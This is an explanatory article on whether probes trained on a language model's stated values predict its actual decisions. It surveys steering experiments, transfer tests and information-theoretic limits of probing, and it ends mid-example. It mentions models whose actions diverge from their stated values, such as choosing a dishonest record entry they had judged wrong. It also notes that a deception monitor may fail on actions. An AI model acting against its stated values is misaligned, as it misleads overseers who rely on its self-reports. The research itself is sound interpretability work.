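# What it shows when a probe for a language model's stated values fails on its decisions

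## What a value probe is and how its transfer is tested

A value probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a large language model's internal activity to detect a value such as fairness or willingness to take risks. The training text often states or describes the value, because such text is easy to produce and label. Researchers can then test the same probe when the model has to make a choice. It sometimes fails there, and researchers disagree about what the failure shows.

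Suppose a researcher collects statements in which a model either endorses fairness or dismisses it, and trains a probe that distinguishes the two with 95% accuracy. The researcher then has the model make a series of choices, such as whether to divide a bonus evenly among a team or give most of it to a friend. The probe predicts these choices with only 52% accuracy, which is about chance. The model may use different internal processes to talk about fairness and to make decisions about it, or the probe may have been poor from the start. Whether the researcher can tell which explanation is right depends on how they built and tested the probe.

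### Why anyone runs the test

A stated value is one that a model endorses, rates or describes when asked about it. For example, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) asks models to rate from 1 to 6 how well each of 40 short descriptions of people fits their own approach. An enacted value is one that an observer infers from a model's choices in concrete tasks or scenarios. If the two always matched, a questionnaire would be enough to predict behaviour.

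A language model's stated values and its decisions do not always match. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 social topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. They paired each scenario with 56 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, then generated one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it for every pairing, 14,784 actions in all. In separate tasks, seven models rated their agreement with each value in each scenario and chose between the two actions. The researchers used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

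Between 14% (GPT-4o) and 19% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of the 7,392 pairings were mismatched. These rates are low partly because the models agreed with most values most of the time, so many pairings would match by chance. Shen and colleagues therefore also computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the two tasks match on the rarer answer, "disagree". GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.564 and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest at 0.179; random answers would score about 0.3. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with the value, then picked the action that expresses it.

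Some of this gap may come from how the questions are asked, since *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) found that a minor change in prompt format can often flip a model's choice. But a mismatch can appear even when the answer options are identical. In one scenario from *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that a character called Dana should make the honest entry in a record. When the prompt put the model in Dana's place with the same options, it made the other entry in 20 of 32 runs.

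Comparisons of this kind use only inputs and outputs, so they leave open whether the mismatch has a counterpart inside the model, as Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. A probe is one way to look for it. Safety researchers also train probes in one setting to detect deception and similar behaviour in another, and Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, give this as a reason for studying transfer. A monitor that works on a model's statements but fails on its actions would miss the most important cases.

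### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token at each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation and written h. In OLMo-2 1B, another small open model, h has 2,048 entries at each of 16 layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so anything a researcher adds to h at one layer carries forward to every later layer (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026).

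A linear probe turns an activation into a single score:

s = w·h + b

The probe computes a score s by multiplying each entry of h by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant b. The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Moving an activation along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not change it. The constant b sets the threshold, and the probe classifies an activation as "fairness" if s is above zero and "not fairness" if it is below. Training adjusts w and b to fit a set of labelled examples as well as possible, while the language model stays fixed.

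Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, built a fairness probe of this sort, along with probes for five other moral categories. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, one with moral content and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson averaged each sentence's activations over all tokens, then trained one probe per layer on 32 of the pairs and kept 8 for testing. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences. With so few examples, many different directions can separate the training set, so good accuracy does not guarantee a meaningful w. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe 200 times on resampled pairs and tested whether the direction stayed stable.

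A probe only reads a model's activations, so researchers use steering to test whether changing them alters the output. A researcher picks a direction v and replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength. The direction can be a probe's w or the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses the second method to construct a vector for a model's tendency to call a tool. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, while it chose between two tasks, adding a probe direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. As they raised the strength from its lowest to its highest setting, the share of runs in which the model chose the steered task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Without that comparison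 the result would mean much less, because any large enough change to the activations may disturb a model.

A direction may carry information about a variable without influencing the model's choices. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests this possibility.

### The transfer protocol

Transfer is how well a probe trained in one context performs in another without retraining. Here, researchers train the probe on the model's stated values (the source context) and apply it to the model's decisions (the target context).

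Training a probe starts with labels in the source context, which may come from the model's own ratings, from the way the researcher wrote the sentences, or from a second model that scores the text. The choice of what to label can determine the result before any transfer is tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 62–75% of the time when trained to identify whether a square held a black or a white piece, but reached 99% when trained to identify whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

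Next the researcher trains the probe and picks a layer and a token to read. A common method is to train a separate probe at every candidate position and keep the one that does best on held-out source examples. Choosing the probe by its performance in the target context would indirectly train it on the target data. The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. For Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes that read only the last token of the prompt performed near chance at most layers, so the study also reports that model's average score over all prompt tokens.

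The researcher then freezes w and b, runs the model on the decision prompts, collects activations at the chosen layer and a matching token, and computes the scores. Choosing the matching token takes judgment because a decision prompt has no single obvious counterpart to the last token of a statement. The candidates are the end of the scenario, the words of each option, and the point just before the answer.

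Three measures of success are common.

- Accuracy is the share of cases that land on the right side of the threshold. Guessing gives 50% when the two classes are equally common. When 80% of the choices go one way, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 80%.
- AUC, the area under the ROC curve, ignores the threshold. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means no ordering at all, 1 a perfect ordering, and 0 a perfectly reversed one.
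- Correlation, usually Pearson's r, suits graded targets such as the strength of a preference. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.

If every score in the target context rises by the same amount, AUC and correlation do not change, but accuracy can fall to 50%.

A transfer score on any of these scales needs a lower and an upper baseline. The lower baseline is chance performance, which is not always the textbook value. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) compares its value probe with probes trained on shuffled labels and with random directions, which show how a meaningless probe scores on the same data. The upper baseline is a probe trained directly in the target context. If that probe succeeds where the transferred one fails, the target activations do encode the information linearly, but along a different direction or with a different threshold. If it also fails, the information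 was not linearly readable at that layer and token, and the failed transfer is little evidence about the source direction.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, made all of these comparisons, but on a question about facts rather than values. The model had to split short biographies into single claims. Yen had altered a year in each biography, and the model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes overrode it with the true one from memory. Yen tested whether a probe trained on a different conflict between text and memory, in question answering, could tell the 108 overrides from the 62 copies. The transferred probe had an AUC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22. At layer 20, the layer chosen by accuracy in the source context, its AUC was 0.63. Probes trained on the claims themselves reached at least 0.98 at every layer. Most random directions at layer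 28 had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.91, so 0.5 is a poor guide to chance on such a small and structured set of examples. With one model and one set of claims, the same procedure therefore succeeds or fails depending on the layer, and even the success only narrowly beats an arbitrary direction.

### Detecting the value and predicting the choice

"The probe fails on decisions" can refer to two different tests.

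One way to test transfer is to check whether the probe still detects which value is at stake in the text of a decision. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, did this for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity. They trained the probes on short abstract discussions of each value, in which GPT-4o had scored every word from 0 to 6 for relevance. They kept the layer with the best correlation on held-out abstract text, then applied the probes to accounts of concrete events and to written reasoning about decisions. Detection transferred in all six models, with texts about a given value scoring higher on that value's probe than on the other nine. This comparison does not measure which of two options a model then picked, and Zhang and colleagues studied choices separately, by steering.

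The other test asks whether the probe's score predicts the option the model picks. Gilg and colleagues provide a template. They had models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and converted the choices into a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more reliably the model picks it. A linear probe trained on 4,000 of the tasks predicted the utilities of unseen tasks with r ≈ 0.87 on Gemma-3-27B. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, while the model played other characters. For an "evil" persona, the predictions correlated only weakly with the persona's own utilities (r = 0.243). But the default assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.146, so a probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative correlation. Because the experiment used choices in both contexts, it tested transfer between personas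 rather than from statements to decisions, though the same measurement would work for either.

A probe can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the bonus example, fairness is at stake whether the model divides the money evenly or favours the friend. A probe that perfectly detects fairness as a topic gives both cases the same high score, so its AUC for predicting the choice is 0.5. Conversely, a direction that tracks how favourably the model represents an option, for whatever reason, may predict choices in fairness dilemmas but fail to distinguish those dilemmas from ones about courage. Researchers who report failed transfer therefore have to specify which test the probe failed. In the invented case, the probe failed to predict choices. The researcher had trained it to separate endorsement from rejection, which is closer to predicting choices than detecting a topic is.

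### Candidate explanations of a failure

When a probe trained on stated values scores near chance on decisions, any of the following could be the reason, alone or in combination:

- The model uses separate mechanisms, with different internal encodings or computations behind its statements and its decisions.
- The labels in the two contexts measure different quantities under the same name.
- The direction still orders the decisions correctly, but the scores have shifted relative to the threshold.
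- The decision activations encode the value in a form that a linear probe cannot read.
- The researcher read the wrong layer or the wrong token.
- There were too few examples to find a reliable direction, or to tell a weak signal from chance.

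## The view that failed transfer reveals separate mechanisms

Separate mechanisms would be the most serious explanation for a failed probe. If a model encodes fairness one way when it talks and another way when it chooses, even a perfect reading of its statements would not tell a researcher how it will act. The argument for this explanation has two premises:

1. If a model's statements and decisions depend on a shared representation of a value, a probe that finds this representation in statements will also work on decisions.
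2. The probe works on new statements but fails on decisions, under controls that would have let it succeed.

It follows that the statements and decisions probably do not depend on a shared representation.

### Which premise carries the weight

Researchers can do a lot to support the second premise by testing enough decisions and training another probe directly on them as an upper baseline. If the directly trained probe predicts the bonus decisions with 90% accuracy and the transferred probe scores 52%, neither chance nor an unreadable encoding explains the gap.

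The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is also the harder one to check. The premise applies only to a probe that has found the shared representation, and high accuracy on statements does not guarantee that the probe has found it. Statements that endorse fairness may also differ from dismissive ones in warmth or word choice. A probe that learned to detect warmth could score 95% on statements and fail on the bonus decisions, even if the model has a single representation of fairness.

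Neuroscientists rely on a related rule when they train decoders on brain activity. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* states that if a decoder trained in one context works well in another, the brain represents the variable in related ways in both. The rule does not imply that the representations are unrelated when the decoder fails, so the inference from failed transfer to separate mechanisms needs its own support.

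One way to support this view is to build the direction by many different methods. A single probe may have picked up warmth instead of the value, but a dozen directions built from unrelated material are less likely to share the same flaw. Another way is to look for what psychologists call a double dissociation, in which one intervention affects mainly statements and another mainly decisions. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a paper from perception research, proves that this pattern rules out a class of simple theories. Let S be how strongly a model states a value and D how strongly its decisions reflect it. Suppose both depend on one internal quantity p, and neither ever falls when p rises. If S is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, p must be lower in condition 1. If D is higher in condition 1, p must be higher there. Both cannot be true, so no single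 quantity of this kind can account for both S and D.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes such a pattern. Fine-tuning a model to avoid five ingredients in dishes raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model's verbal self-report was still more accurate than a probe, so the loss was specific to listing the constraints, and a different question would have produced a different dissociation.

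The proof works only if researchers know which way each measure runs, because reversing one of them turns a dissociation into an association, as *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains. Even then, ruling out a single quantity does not establish two separate modules, because double dissociations can also emerge in distributed systems that have no cleanly separable parts, including artificial neural networks. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes this point about inferences from brain injury.

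### Nine ways to make a model take risks

Kocielnik and colleagues used both strategies to study risk-taking. They start from three possible explanations for why a model's self-reports and behaviour disagree. The first is that the model computes them from different internal representations. The second is that the model has one representation, but separate pathways turn it into a rating in one context and an action in the other. The third is that the disagreement comes from the questions, because a questionnaire item and a task prompt may never put the model in comparable states. In that case, the disagreement isn't evidence about how the model represents risk.

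All three accounts fit the same inputs and outputs, so Kocielnik and colleagues steered the models. They added the same direction at the same standardised strength while a model filled in a questionnaire and, in a separate session, while it performed a task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that in a shared session, a model's answers and behaviour may agree because the questions prime the behaviour or because a compliant model endorses whatever policy the prompt presents.

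The experiment used four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Each performed two tasks that psychologists use to measure risk-taking in people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards and what it stands to gain or lose, then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, every pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the model states how many times it would pump. The score is the log-odds that the model commits to more than half the maximum. For k cards, this is

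log P(k > 16) − log P(k ≤ 16).

The DOSPERT questionnaire resembles the tasks more closely than the BFI-44 does. It asks how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things, including gambling. The BFI-44 contains 44 general self-descriptions, none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined its five personality scores into a risk-taking profile taken from research on people.

The nine methods for building a direction fall into three groups. Two methods used instructions for a specific task, such as "Take maximum risks". Two used no descriptive text. For these, the researchers showed the model a set of card or balloon problems, ranked the problems by how far the model itself would go, and contrasted its activations on the high-ranked and low-ranked ones. One of the two fitted a logistic probe to that contrast, so its steering direction was a probe direction. The other five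 methods used descriptions of a person. Three described a risk-taker, such as someone who puts a big share of income into a speculative stock, and two described the matching personality profile without mentioning risk.

For comparison, the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions. They measured each direction's effect as the difference between adding and subtracting it, divided by the standard deviation of the random directions' effects. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, on the intended side. Each cell in the table covers one method in one model on one task or questionnaire.

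| Source of the direction | Effect on the tasks | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person (5 methods) | 0 of 40 cells; medians 0.7 (risk-taker) and 0.4 (personality) | 31 of 40 cells; medians 6.6 and 8.9 |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | 16 of 16 cells; median 42.1 | median 1.8, within the range of random directions |
| Task instructions (2 methods) | 11 of 16 cells; median 6.2 | 24 of 32 cells; medians 6.9 (BFI-44) and 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

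In the first two rows, steering with a description of a risk-taker makes a model describe itself as one, but does not reliably make it turn over more cards. Steering with its own past choices does make it turn over more cards, without reliably changing how it describes itself. Raising the strength up to eightfold did not change this pattern, and neither did giving the descriptions as ordinary prompts. The prompts affected the models about eleven times as much as steering at the standard strength, but still mostly changed their questionnaire answers. The balloon results are somewhat uncertain, because valid answers received only about 4% of the models' probability on that task.

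Task instructions seem to be an exception, since they affected both stated values and decisions. But Kocielnik and colleagues traced most of their effect on the tasks to wording. A direction built from "Always turn over many cards", which doesn't mention risk, shifted the card task by 2.9 log-odds, compared with 1.9 for the direction built from the instruction to take maximum risks. They then built twelve directions for surface features, such as large quantities and rating formats, and subtracted them from the steering vectors. After the subtraction, directions built from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on the tasks and did not exceed the random range at any strength, while choice-based directions kept 74%.

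The directions that affected the tasks were also nearly at right angles to those that affected the questionnaires. A small overlap can still matter: in one of the study's tests, removing 5% of an instruction vector's length cost it 59% of its effect. A more direct check is to delete whatever a steering vector v shares with the directions from the other side and see what still works. If the unit vectors q₁, q₂, … span those directions, the edited vector is

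v − Σ (v·qᵢ) qᵢ.

After this edit, task instructions kept 97% of their effect on the tasks and 102% on the questionnaires (the excess over 100% is within the margin of error). Choice-based directions kept 92% of their effect on the tasks. The effect of these vectors on either the tasks or the questionnaires therefore did not depend on anything they shared with the vectors for the other.

### What steering adds to a failed probe

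These are steering results, so they test something different from a transfer score. Transfer fails when a direction learned from statements does not predict decisions. In the 0 of 40 result, pushing a model along such a direction did not change its decisions. If both held for the same direction, the case for separate mechanisms would be stronger than with either finding alone, because a critic could no longer argue that the direction drives decisions but is hard to read when the model makes them.

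However, a trait direction that fails to steer card choices may still predict them. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes that recognised value-laden responses almost perfectly, with an F1 score of about 0.95. Used as steering vectors, the same probes were weaker than simple differences between average activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, while the differences raised them by 2.41.

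The steering experiment also weakens but does not exclude the third account, which attributes the gap to the questions. If a questionnaire and a card game put a model in incomparable states, adding the same vector to both does not make them comparable. Applying the proof about double dissociations raises a similar problem. Kocielnik and colleagues found that interventions can move a model's self-reports and behaviour independently, even in opposite directions, which is the pattern the proof requires. But the proof assumes that p has the same value when the researcher measures S as when they measure D. The questionnaire and the task were separate runs, and the same vector could change a shared p by different amounts in each.

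### Statements against decisions, or one task against another

The most awkward result for the separate-mechanisms view is that even the choice-based directions transfer poorly between tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues built directions separately from each task and tested them on the other, where they kept only 7% of their effect. One direction from the card task shifted card choices by 0.85 log-odds and balloon choices by 0.12. A direction built the same way from the balloon task shifted balloon choices by 1.63 and card choices by 0.03.

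Seven per cent of the median effect is about 3 random-direction units, which is below the 3.5 the researchers required and not far above the 1.8 these directions reached on the questionnaires. By this measure, transfer between the card game and the balloon game is almost as weak as transfer between the card game and a questionnaire. Both games involve decisions, so a divide between stating and deciding cannot explain the failed transfer between them. The divide may instead be between individual tasks.

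The results differed on the questionnaires, where directions built from descriptions of a risk-taker had a median effect of 7.1 on the BFI-44 and 5.8 on DOSPERT, and those built from personality profiles had 8.9 and 8.8. The models' self-descriptions therefore seem to depend on something much more general than their choices do. Kocielnik and colleagues note that research on people has found a similar pattern, in which risk questionnaires agree with one another but risk tasks correlate weakly both with each other and with the questionnaires.

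The choice-based directions may be so local simply because they encode how favourable the board is, which has no counterpart in a balloon game or a personality test. A model presumably turns over many cards when the odds are good, such as when there are few loss cards or large gains, so a direction that separates these problems from the rest could encode the odds. The twelve surface directions do not rule this out, since none of them varies the odds. If the choice-based directions do encode the odds, their weak effect on questionnaires is not evidence that the model represents its stated and enacted attitudes to risk separately.

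Supporting a claim of separate mechanisms requires testing two probes on the bonus decisions, one trained on statements about fairness and one trained on a different set of fairness decisions. If only the probe trained on decisions transfers, the other probe's failure does match the difference between stating and deciding. If both fail, the bonus task may simply be unlike the other tasks.

### Shared processing later in the network

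Deleting an overlap from a steering vector tests what the vector carries when it enters the network, but not what happens to the signal afterwards. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also deleted the chosen directions from the model's activations at every layer and every token. The losses were much larger. Deleting the directions of other methods that worked on the same side reduced the effects on the tasks to 61% (task instructions) and 40% (own choices), and the effects on the questionnaires to 38% (risk-taker descriptions) and 32% (personality profiles).

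Those figures concern dependence within self-reports and within decisions, but one result connects the two. Deleting the choice-based directions from only the steering vectors left the questionnaire effect of task instructions at 102%, while deleting them throughout the network left it at 29%. Directions that come from decisions, and barely affect self-reports when injected, therefore span something that steering depends on to affect self-reports.

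It is unclear what the common stage does, and Kocielnik and colleagues decline to interpret this result. The stage may produce numbers, since the answer is a rating on both questionnaires and a count on both tasks. A further test on the questionnaires fits this idea: deleting the twelve surface directions throughout the network eliminated steering, while deleting twelve random directions left 99% of it. But deleting the surface directions also shifted the models' unsteered answers, so it may have damaged their ability to respond at all. If the common stage handles numbers, it is shared processing without a shared representation of risk, and it gives no reason to expect a value probe to transfer.

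### Partial separation

Two mechanisms can also overlap in part, instead of being fully shared or fully separate. Han and colleagues looked for such overlap, though they compared two ways of expressing a value, not statements and decisions. They call a value intrinsic when the model expresses it without being told to, and prompted when a system prompt tells the model to prioritise it. For each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, they collected responses to real user queries under both conditions, had GPT-4o-mini sort the responses by whether they expressed the value, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This gave an intrinsic and a prompted vector for each value.

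The intrinsic and prompted vectors pointed in partly similar directions at every layer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the intrinsic vectors raised its scores on a six-point English questionnaire by 1.86 points on average, and steering with the prompted vectors raised them by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector its projection onto the other. After that, the intrinsic vectors raised scores by only 0.23 points, so nearly all of their effect came from the shared part, while the prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.31. Geometry alone cannot explain this difference, because removing the projections shortens both vectors by the same proportion at any given layer.

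Much of what was left of the prompted vectors may have little to do with any particular value. The difference between the prompted and the intrinsic vector was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476. Steering along the average difference made models follow instructions more closely even in unrelated tasks, such as translating with a specified grammatical gender. The prompted mechanism therefore seems to combine the shared encoding of a value with a general tendency to follow instructions. A probe trained on prompted statements could pick up both, but the signal from instruction-following would be missing in any context without an instruction.

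Han and colleagues also found that both kinds of vector made a model's advice on written dilemmas express the target value more strongly. So a single direction can affect both self-ratings and open-ended advice, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues' trait directions did not affect self-ratings together with card and balloon choices. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. But the results do not contradict each other, because advising a fictional manager is closer to stating a value than to acting on it, and the studies tested different values with vectors built from different material.

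Transfer scores show partial overlap as well. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on moral judgements from five ethical frameworks: deontology (rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue (character), justice and commonsense morality. They tested each probe on the other four frameworks in six models, always at 65% of the model's depth. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe classified virtue scenarios with 67% accuracy, while a commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, which is about chance. Some transfers failed in only one direction. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the other frameworks scored near chance on virtue, but the virtue probe did moderately well on those frameworks.

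The probes stayed confident even when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the frameworks share enough structure to trigger confident but incorrect answers. A uniform shift in the scores could also explain the confident errors, because a linear probe's confidence reflects only how far a score lies from the threshold.

The study's own follow-up checks weaken the case for separate ethical representations. When the scenarios were reworded without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the originals, so the probes had partly learned how each dataset was written. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. The prompts also differed by framework. The virtue prompts were about whether a behaviour reflects a trait, while the commonsense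 prompts were about whether something is morally acceptable, and there is no reason to expect a probe for acceptability to identify traits correctly. Since every context in this study calls for a judgement, transfer can be near chance between two kinds of statement even when no decision is involved.

Other experiments suggest several forms that partial separation can take:

- One process may use a small part of what another uses. In OLMo-3, according to *Principled Under Pressure*, the decision to refuse a request draws on a single harm-related direction within a broad moral subspace, while moral judgement draws on about two-thirds of that subspace. The model's choice of action does not appear to follow the direction that refusal uses.
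- Two processes may start from the same information and then keep separate copies. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tests this with colours instead of ethical values. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one subspace flipped the colour the model reported but not the conclusion it drew from that colour by a rule, and changing another subspace did the reverse. Both depended on the same original colour. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3.
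- Two contexts may reuse most of a representation with some distortion. Gilg and colleagues tested preference probes on every ordered pair of seven personas. All the probes transferred better than the similarity between the personas' preferences would predict, but each remained biased towards the persona it was trained on.

A simple model shows what partial overlap does to a transfer score. Suppose a value separates two groups of decisions by d standard deviations along its true direction, and the activations vary equally in all directions around each group's average. If the transferred probe's direction has cosine c with the true one, the separation it picks up is c·d, and its AUC is

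AUC = Φ(c·d / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d = 3, a perfectly aligned probe has an AUC of 0.98. At c = 0.3 the AUC falls to 0.74, and at c = 0.1 to 0.58. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the exact figures will differ. An AUC of 0.74 would still be a sign that something is shared. With 30 decisions of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.075, so a score of 0.58 could come from a weakly shared representation or from none.

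## The view that a failed probe says little about the model

A probe's transfer score may be near chance because the model's stated values and decisions only weakly share a representation, or because the probe was unsuited to the task. Some researchers therefore hold that a failed probe supports almost no conclusion about the model. They start from the difference between showing that something exists and showing that it does not.

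### One decoder against every decoder

Suppose a linear probe reads the activations at layer 20 on the last token of a prompt and predicts with 90% accuracy whether a model will divide the bonus evenly. This shows that at least one function recovers the choice from the activations, which refutes the claim that they carry no information about it. No finite number of failed probes can prove that claim, because it covers every function at every layer and token.

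Let F be the set of functions that count as decoders, and h(l, t) the activation at layer l and token t. A success shows that

for some f in F, some l and some t, f(h(l, t)) predicts the choice.

Absence would mean that

for every f in F, every l and every t, f(h(l, t)) fails to predict it.

A failed experiment covers only a small part of the second statement. Training a linear probe directly on decisions searches all linear functions at one layer and token, so with plenty of data, its failure is evidence against all of them. The separate-mechanisms view relies on the failure of a transferred probe, which is evidence against only one function.

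Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, calls the principle the detection–absence asymmetry and applies it to two null results. Sion tried to decode, from a language model's activations, the path the model did not take in simple rule-based environments. The first probe scored 2.0% on 293 pairs of test cases, while a baseline using only the text and the observed choice scored 19.5%. The model computes its activations from that same text, so the probe is probably the reason for the low score. In a redesigned test that had passed its positive controls, decoding reached 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion takes neither result as evidence that the model lacks a representation of the other path.

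Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also take this view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They say researchers should not conclude from low probe accuracy that information is "not encoded", because the probe may not be expressive enough.

Some researchers do infer from a failed probe that the information is absent. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) compares a model with a converted version, Cloe, whose weights can take only three values. A linear probe on the final layer found the right answer to four-option exam questions 43.76% of the time for the original model and 26.19% for Cloe, where guessing gives 25%. The study concludes that the specialist information is "substantially absent" from Cloe's activations. It first checked the probe on synthetic data, where the probe scored 100% when the answer was linearly encoded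 and about chance when the answer was missing. But the check included no data with the answer encoded non-linearly, so it does not show that the probe could distinguish that case from a missing answer.

### What an unrestricted decoder could recover

A researcher can't close the gap simply by making F, the family of allowed decoders, as large as possible. If an arbitrarily powerful decoder failed, the information would have to be missing, but such a decoder would almost never fail, for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned.

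The mutual information I(Y; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, no function g can increase it:

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this to language models. Let X be the input text and h(X) the activations. The activations cannot carry more information about any label Y than the text does. If no two inputs ever produce the same activations, it is also possible in principle to work back from the activations to the text, and the inequality then holds in the other direction too. So

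I(Y; h(X)) = I(Y; X).

An unrestricted decoder can therefore recover from the activations exactly what the input already held.

Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different inputs give different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved this for decoder-only models, the family that includes most current chatbots. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the main result concerns the final hidden state at the last token, and it holds with probability 1 when the model's initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. These results ignore rounding in real computers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also points out that although the problem of recovering the input has a single correct answer, computing it efficiently is hard.

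The information that a value probe looks for is therefore almost always present in the model's activations. Whether a prompt puts fairness at stake is a property of the prompt, so an unrestricted decoder could recover it even if fairness had no effect on the model's decisions. The model's choice can also be recovered with perfect accuracy, provided that the model always gives its most probable answer, because the layers after layer 20 compute that choice from the layer 20 activations across all tokens. Those activations thus contain information about the bonus decision even if a linear probe scores 52%.

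The one exception is when the relevant text has not yet appeared in the prompt, which we can check without a probe. The activation at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so no decoder can detect the friend in activations from before the prompt mentions the friend.

Pimentel and colleagues also show how little a failed probe constrains the amount of information. Any probe q gives a lower bound,

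I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | h),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the activations and H_q(Y | h) is the probe's average log loss in bits. The bound holds because an imperfect probe can only have a higher loss than the best possible one. Suppose the two classes are equally common, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, and the probe is as confident as its accuracy warrants. A probe with 95% accuracy on statements then shows that the activations carry at least 0.71 bits about the label. One with 52% accuracy on decisions shows that they carry at least 0.001 bits, which is compatible with almost any amount up to the full bit.

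The bound can be loose enough to reverse a comparison. Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and from simple word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations must carry at least as much information, since they also identify the word. But in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with the word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, even though they picked the best of 50 probes for each estimate and allowed non-linear ones.

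### Usable information

Since an unrestricted decoder would succeed nearly everywhere, a comparison between layers or contexts is only informative if it limits the decoder. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this limit into the definition of information. Let V be a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that a member of V can achieve, or get arbitrarily close to, when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

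I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much lower. An encrypted message carries full information about the sender's plans in the ordinary sense, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though, by the data-processing inequality, no processing of the message can increase its mutual information with the plans.

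A small example shows how much depends on V. Suppose an activation has only two entries, h₁ and h₂. The first is +1 if option A is the even split of the bonus and −1 if option B is. The second is +1 if the model leans towards A and −1 if it leans towards B. The four combinations are equally common, and Y is whether the model picks the even split.

| Even split | Model leans towards | h₁ | h₂ | h₁h₂ | Picks the even split? |
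|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| A | B | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| B | A | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| B | B | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

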